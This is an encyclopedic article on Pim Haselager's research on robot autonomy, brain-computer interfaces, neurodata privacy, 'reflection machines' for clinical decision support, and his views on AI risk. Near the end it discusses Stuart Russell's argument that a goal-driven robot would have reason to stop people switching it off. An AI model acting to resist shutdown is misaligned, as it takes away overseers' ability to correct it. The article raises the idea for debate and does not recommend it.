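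This argument also applies to the rod study. If no test can find representations, no test can establish their absence either, so the "non-representational" in the 2002 title can mean only that the model doesn't use them. That is still useful to know, since a simpler model is better if it predicts as well. Keijzer, in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, noted that those who wanted to do without representations remained a minority, whose criticism others tended to treat as a non-issue. Haselager differed from both groups in thinking that the criticism was serious but that the critics, too, lacked a way to prove their point.

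### Robots with goals of their own

Haselager's work on robots shifted from their knowledge to their goals. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005), he observed that engineers and philosophers mean different things by autonomy. A blog post on the article, *Autonomy* (2007), summarizes the argument. For engineers, a robot is autonomous if it copes with unpredictable events without outside help. Philosophers usually also require that an agent act on goals it has chosen. Since programmers give robots their goals, philosophers can readily dismiss the idea that robots are autonomous. Roboticists can ignore this objection just as easily, since some philosophers doubt that even people choose freely.

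Haselager proposed that a goal can belong to a system that didn't choose it. You never chose to need food, but your hunger is still yours because it matters to you whether you eat. On his account, a robot's goals are its own when they arise as its body and control system together try to maintain homeostasis, a stable internal condition. A robot vacuum cleaner serves its owner's goal when it removes dust, but it is in some sense pursuing its own goal when it regulates its energy level, even though it isn't free to ignore that goal. Haselager thought that evolutionary robotics could take this further. Designers in that field leave a robot's behaviour to variation and selection, and could let its body evolve along with its control system.

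In *The meaningful body*, Haselager and Gonzalez (2006) set a stricter standard. They doubted that existing robots were embodied and suggested calling them "physicalized", because their materials were more like those of cars and aeroplanes than those of organisms. They thought signs would have little chance of meaning anything to a robot as long as it lacked four features of living bodies: autopoiesis (a system's continuous production of its own parts), metabolism, self-organization, and "centrifugal" development, in which a body grows from the inside outward instead of being assembled from finished parts.

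The vacuum cleaner shows why they might want more than homeostasis. If its battery runs out, it stands still until someone charges it, and nothing has been lost. An animal that stops eating breaks down, because it has to keep rebuilding the body it eats with. So success or failure matters to the animal in a way that a flat battery doesn't matter to a vacuum cleaner.

In *Self-Organization and Life* (2005), Gonzalez, Haselager and colleagues had already tried to say what is special about living things. They drew on Aristotle, for whom organisms have within themselves the source of their own movement and growth. They also considered the obvious objection that genes fix in advance how a limb or a face will develop, so organs don't organize themselves. They replied that the genetic code itself may have arisen through self-organization. That may be true, but it leaves open how much of an animal's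 development today follows a plan.

In 2007 Haselager, Gonzalez and Itiel Dror edited a special issue of *Pragmatics & Cognition*, "Mechanicism and Autonomy", on what robotics can teach us about human thought and action. Clark and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher wrote for it, and Hooijmans and Keijzer (2007) discussed the biological side of the question in *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition*. Gonzalez also cared about the question because, as she told Jorge, she feared what a strictly mechanistic view might do to people's image of themselves if nobody studied its ethical consequences.

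The best reply to Haselager and Gonzalez accepts that goals require something to be at stake, but denies that this requires a biological body. *Glamour muscles* (2023) defines embodiment as a continual negotiation over a body's function, design and integrity, including active resistance to its own destruction. Having a body that moves around is therefore not enough, and a computer program that can't move through space could be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

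A program might have to earn the money for its own computing time and repair its own code, and disappear for good if it failed. It would have no metabolism in the biological sense, but it would have to keep working to go on existing. That need could be the program's own even though a programmer set it up this way, because evolution set people up to need food, and Haselager himself argued that a goal can be ours without our having chosen it.

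This reply weakens the 2006 position more than the 2005 one. Homeostasis is a matter of how a system is organized, and nothing in the idea rules out a machine. To exclude the program, Haselager and Gonzalez would have to show that living matter contributes something that the same organization in another material couldn't. Their four features describe organisms well, and organisms are the only systems we know to have goals of their own, but this doesn't show that all four features are necessary for having such goals. Haselager could still answer that almost no machine comes close to the imagined program, which is enough to support his later, more modest claim that AI has no wants of its own.

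## Ethics of brain technology and AI at the Donders Institute

Haselager had asked in Marília when a robot's goals are its own, and at the Donders Institute he asked when a machine's movement is still the action of the person whose brain is driving it. Later he also worked on the data that brain devices collect and on software that advises doctors, and he argued in public about what people should fear from AI.

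### Whether a BCI user caused an action

A brain-computer interface (BCI), such as one that steers a wheelchair, often picks up brain signals through electrodes on the scalp. These signals are noisy and vary widely, both between people and within one person, so designers make the device itself more intelligent to correct errors. If a user tries to steer through a doorway and the wheelchair adjusts the course at the last moment, control passes from the user to the wheelchair without any indication. Haselager argued in 2013 that, whether or not the movement succeeds, the user may not know if it was their own.

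This uncertainty affects the sense of agency, the experience of being the one who causes an action. People can feel that they did something when they didn't, or do something without feeling that they did. Haselager thought this could matter in court, because criminal convictions often require proof that the accused had a guilty mind. That is hard to establish if the accused can't tell whether they acted.

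In *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, a chapter Haselager co-wrote, Vlek, van Acken and colleagues (2014) tried out the idea with a fake BCI. Six students wore an electrode cap and heard either "thumbs up" or "okay". They then imagined moving their left or right hand, and 2.5 seconds after the instruction a virtual hand on a screen made a gesture. The students were actually watching prerecorded films, which showed the wrong gesture in 10% of the 60 trials to imitate the errors of a good BCI. On average, they rated their control and conscious will at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, and one said, "I think I did something wrong a few times".

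In a second pilot with eight people, the gesture either resembled the imagined movement or didn't. The ratings were 4.2 and 3.7 respectively, a difference too small to mean much with so few people (p = 0.17).

Vlek and colleagues compared these ratings with an average of 3.0 in an earlier experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, whose participants saw another person's arms where their own should have been. But Wegner's participants knew the arms weren't theirs, whereas the Nijmegen students believed they were in control because the experimenters had told them so. The pilots also had no comparison group with a working BCI. They suggest that people can take responsibility for a machine that doesn't respond to them, but they don't test the case Haselager described in 2013, in which user and device both contribute.

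*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) comes closer to real use by studying a paralysed person whose BCI decoded motor cortex activity to restore hand function. The experimenters varied how well the action matched the person's intention. The phase of a brain rhythm just before the movement predicted whether the person felt in control. This feeling therefore seems to depend partly on the state of the brain before the movement, which fits Haselager's doubt that the feeling is a reliable guide to who caused an action. Only one paralysed person took part, but a further experiment with healthy people also linked such rhythms to ratings of agency.

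Haselager's group also studied what people are reporting when they report an intention. In 1983 Benjamin Libet found that a slow build-up of brain activity, the readiness potential, began on average 500 milliseconds before a voluntary movement and 350 milliseconds before the moment when people reported intending to move. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and the conscious intention comes too late to matter.

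Verbaarschot, Farquhar and Haselager (2015), in *Lost in time*, repeated the experiment and found that technical choices could change the result. When they used one method of determining the start of the readiness potential, one participant's intention came before it. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, compared two ways of asking people about their intentions. When people reported the timing themselves, they placed their awareness of an intention about 150 milliseconds before they acted. When the experimenters repeatedly asked them whether they were intending to act, the intention appeared up to two seconds before the action, around the time the brain began to prepare.

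For *Tuning into the brain* (2025), Haselager and his co-authors re-analysed five of their published experiments, which had measured both how the brain prepares a movement and how people experience intending it. They found that signals like the readiness potential are among the last stages of brain processing before a movement. They argue that the brain uses such a signal as information when someone has to report an intention, and that in some experiments the signal may trigger the report. Similarly, a rumbling stomach can help you say whether you are hungry, but it isn't a decision to eat. If they are right, Libet's result doesn't show that the brain decides before the person does.

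Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, also interrupted people with questions, but found that the build-up beforehand was unrelated to whether they reported being aware of preparing to move. This finding directly challenges the 2016 result. It conflicts less clearly with *Tuning into the brain*, because it concerns the early readiness potential, and the two papers could both be right if only the last part of the signal affects what people report. Testing this will require new experiments, since the Nijmegen paper re-uses the group's own data.

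The Nijmegen account implies that a BCI that responds to the readiness potential could move before its user would report any intention. If the user's report draws on the same signal, asking the user afterwards is a poor way to find out whether the user or the device started the movement.

### Data from consumer headsets

BCIs also record data, and by 2018 anyone could pay about $50 to $800 for a headset that measured brain activity. Manufacturers sold them for meditation, games and concentration training. In *Brain leaks and consumer neurotechnology* (2018), Ienca, Haselager and Emanuel argued that neither the technology nor the law protected users' data well enough.

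Their most striking evidence came from an experiment in which researchers showed users of a consumer headset pictures of things such as bank cards and digits. A brain response known as the P300 helped the researchers identify which pictures meant something to the user. According to Ienca and colleagues, this improved guesses about private information by roughly 15–40% on average compared with chance. Such an improvement would be useful to a thief, though it is far from reading a PIN directly from someone's brain.

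A company can collect brain data without hacking anyone, because users agree to its terms. The headset manufacturer Emotiv reserved the right to collect brain recordings, information on how people used its products, and anything it could infer from combining the two. If customers logged in through a social network, Emotiv could link the recordings to their profile there. In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applied if a hospital supplied the headset and its app, but not if the same person bought the headset online. Ienca and colleagues criticized rules that depend on where data come from rather than on what they are and how companies use them.

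They wanted companies to say where they store brain data, who else may use them, and who is liable after a leak. Companies should link the data to social media only if users actively agree, and users should be able to erase their data at any time. They also recommended a technical safeguard that removes everything except the intended command from the signal before the device sends it on. They welcomed the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which became enforceable in May 2018. After that, Emotiv dropped a clause that gave it an "irrevocable, perpetual license" to its users' brain data.

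Wexler (2019), from Emanuel's department at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed in *Separating Neuroethics from Neurohype* that the subject deserved attention, but wrote that factual and conceptual errors in the commentary distorted its account of consumer devices, their regulation, and the scientific evidence. Ienca, Haselager and Emanuel published a two-page reply in the same journal in September 2019.

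They also issued a correction, and one of its details supports the charge of hype. The original table listed a headset costing about $500 to $600 as recording MEG, a type of brain measurement that had until then required superconducting laboratory equipment. The headset actually recorded EMG, the electrical activity of muscles. The correction also says that Flappy Whale, an experimental game that the commentary had cited as a second example of extracting private information, used only EEG, not MEG. But it doesn't address a more important problem, which is that the commentary cites the game as evidence that subliminal pictures can reveal private information, even though it says players saw the pictures openly.

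Wexler had a point about the science, at least where the commentary moves from laboratory results to what a cheap headset can reveal. The argument about data protection is stronger because it doesn't depend on headsets being able to read minds. Companies were storing brain recordings and could link them to people's profiles, and US health privacy law mostly didn't cover headsets that people bought for themselves. Even if a recording reveals little today, a company that keeps it can analyse it again with better methods in ten years.

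### Software that questions a decision

In medicine, Haselager was concerned with people who are formally in charge of a decision but contribute little to it. A decision support system is software that advises a person, such as a doctor, who makes the final decision. European law relies heavily on that person. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by a machine, and the AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them. But people get tired and bored, and they have little reason to check a system that is usually right.

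In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) warn that people kept in the loop to oversee a system can end up "under" the loop, handing out "stamps of approval". They want meaningful human control, in which people understand what a system does and can answer for it, not just formally approve it.

Haselager proposed a second program that asks questions, and in 2022 he and three colleagues presented a prototype of this "reflection machine". Suppose a child has stomach pain, the decision support system suggests winter flu, and the doctor agrees. The reflection machine might then ask whether the doctor has considered how the child is doing at school. It doesn't offer its own diagnosis, and the doctor can keep or change the original one.

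To choose a question, the prototype uses a table that records how strongly each symptom or other feature is associated with each possible answer. It compares the doctor's answer, a, with something else, b, which can be the facts of the case or the answer that the decision support system gave. Its confidence in the doctor's answer is

confidence = 1 − (sum of |aᵢ − bᵢ|) / 2n

where n is the number of features whose link to the doctor's answer is known. Take two features, with invented numbers. Flu has a value of 0.8 for fever and 0.7 for tiredness. The child has no fever, which counts as −0.9, and isn't tired, which counts as −0.8. The differences are 1.7 and 1.5, so the confidence is 1 − 3.2/4 = 0.2, or 20%. The mismatch is larger for fever, so the machine would most likely ask about fever.

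The team tested the prototype on two medical and two legal cases, each with four plausible answers. One legal case was about whether a shooting was self-defence. Since a random guess would be right 25% of the time, they wanted the machine to ask a specific question only when its confidence fell below 25%. Over 50 runs, about nine-tenths of the scores were below this threshold when the machine compared the answer with the facts of the case, but only about a fifth were when it compared the answer with that of the decision support system.

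These numbers show that the calculation works, but not that the questions are good. The team generated the strengths of the associations at random and wrote each case to include evidence for all four answers, so no single answer could fit the facts well. The comparison with the decision support system has a more basic weakness, because it produces no questions when the doctor has simply accepted the recommendation, which is when a question is most needed. The team recognized this and recommended combining the methods.

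They also ran a pilot with 20 people to see whether the questions affected their sense of agency. It found no clear trend.

The 2023 paper applies the idea to chronic low back pain, for which a Nijmegen clinic uses a decision support system to predict who will benefit from surgery. It describes a 40-year-old man whose legs hurt when he walked and who tended to lean forward. His estimated chance of benefiting from surgery was 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a pain programme instead. A physiotherapist there suspected a narrowed spinal canal, which a scan confirmed, and three months after an operation his symptoms were gone. A reflection machine could have prompted the surgeon with a question about these symptoms earlier.

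The example is persuasive partly because we know the outcome. If the estimate was sound, 72 of every 100 patients with the same profile wouldn't benefit from surgery, and questions about it could lead to needless scans or operations for some of them. A fair test would also have to count those patients.

Similar attempts have had mixed results. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, reports in a summary of earlier research that delaying explanations or giving them only on request can reduce overreliance, but that people liked the most effective methods least. Showing physicians the evidence for and against a decision didn't make them more accurate, although they liked the chance to reflect. Phrasing explanations as questions did improve people's judgement, which is the most encouraging result for Haselager's approach.

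He and his colleagues then worked on which questions to ask. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues combined Socratic questioning with an existing collection of questions about AI systems and their explanations. They concentrated on clinical decisions and asked five researchers for feedback. They did not want to rely on explanations alone, because explanations can make people trust a machine's advice even more. In March 2026 the same team followed this with *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*. The main question, whether reflection machines improve real decisions, is still open. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (2026), Fischer was still planning a study and looking for a suitable decision task.

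Haselager takes a similar view of chatbots. He told Vox that he hardly uses ChatGPT, but that students have to learn to work with such tools. When students say these tools help them generate ideas, he objects that they are "giving them away" and will never find out what they really think.

### Superintelligence, companies and Europe

Haselager has argued since at least 2017 that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, should not be people's main worry about AI. Much of the public debate about AI's dangers is about superintelligence, and in comparison a doctor who trusts a program too much may seem a minor problem.

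That year he gave a lecture to Nijmegen's AI students, which Vox reported. In response to Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, Haselager said that people already do what they fear a superintelligence would do, and mentioned nuclear war, global warming and the abuse of animals. He asked why everyone was so focused on superintelligence and not on "supermorality". He also pointed out that nobody expects their computer to get fed up and demand something in return for its work, and that we don't understand how a computer could come to care about fairness. Radboud University's list of his publications includes "Superethics instead of superintelligence", a 2020 article he wrote with Giulio Mecacci.

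By May 2025 he was more concerned with companies. He told Vox that we are like children with a chainsaw, a tool that can do a lot of damage but can't decide what it wants. He thinks worrying too much about a machine seizing power distracts us from the American technology companies that already have it. He also thinks big companies talk about superintelligence to divert attention from their responsibility for their products. He considers the opacity of AI systems a more urgent problem, since we hand over decisions about health, money and policing to systems whose workings we can't explain.

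Researchers who take the loss of human control seriously don't usually assume that a machine would become conscious or resentful. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Haselager's point about the fed-up computer is a good answer to films like *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address Russell's argument, which requires only that the robot have a goal and be able to plan.

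His point about human cruelty doesn't answer Russell either, since one danger doesn't make another smaller. It works better as an argument about which danger to address first, but even then the two concerns overlap more than he suggests. A company that rushes out opaque systems to users who approve whatever the systems recommend also makes a loss of control more likely. His own research on reflection machines is about one of the weaknesses that worry Russell's side, which is that human oversight can be formally in place and still fail in practice.

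In the May 2025 interview, Haselager said he wasn't afraid because he didn't expect "genuine understanding, sentience, and general intelligence any time soon". Performance can test only part of this prediction. By late 2026, AI systems had proved long-open mathematical conjectures and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fell short of professionals in much other paid work, so it is debatable whether they have general intelligence. But their achievements undercut his remark that AI is "a lot dumber" than people tend to believe, and general intelligence looks much closer than he suggested.

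Haselager says that a medical decision support system doesn't know what it feels like to be ill, and he could be right even if the system diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor. Understanding is harder to classify than sentience, because some people use the word to mean the ability to use knowledge well, which performance can test, while others mean something closer to experience. But if he is right that these systems feel nothing, we can infer little from that about their safety, because Russell's robot could be dangerous without feeling anything.

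Haselager sees two main models of AI, the American one of growing as fast as possible whatever the consequences, and the Chinese one of using AI to control citizens. He wants Europe to develop a third that respects human rights and protects democracy. In a February 2025 interview with Radboud University, he said that regulation could make AI better and more acceptable to users, but that the EU would also have to support it financially. He cautioned organizations that they don't always have to be first, citing Google's failed augmented-reality glasses as a technology that disappointed its early enthusiasts.

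He thinks this kind of AI could also sell in countries such as Australia and India, and in South America. He cites Australia's decision not to use the Chinese model DeepSeek for government work. This is weak evidence of demand for a European alternative, since a government that rejects a Chinese model can buy an American one.

He has some criticisms of regulation. In the announcement of a November 2024 talk for ELLIS Unit Nijmegen's *ELLIS MeetUp Nijmegen* (2024), he wrote that attempts to regulate can become "chaotic", citing the AI Act and the debate about "neurorights" (proposed rights over one's own brain and mind). Six months later he told Vox that Europe's digital laws were far from optimal but rested on good principles, and compared them to an adult who comes into the room to take away the chainsaw. He added that this doesn't help much if there are chainsaws everywhere, because the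 adult can't always be in the room.
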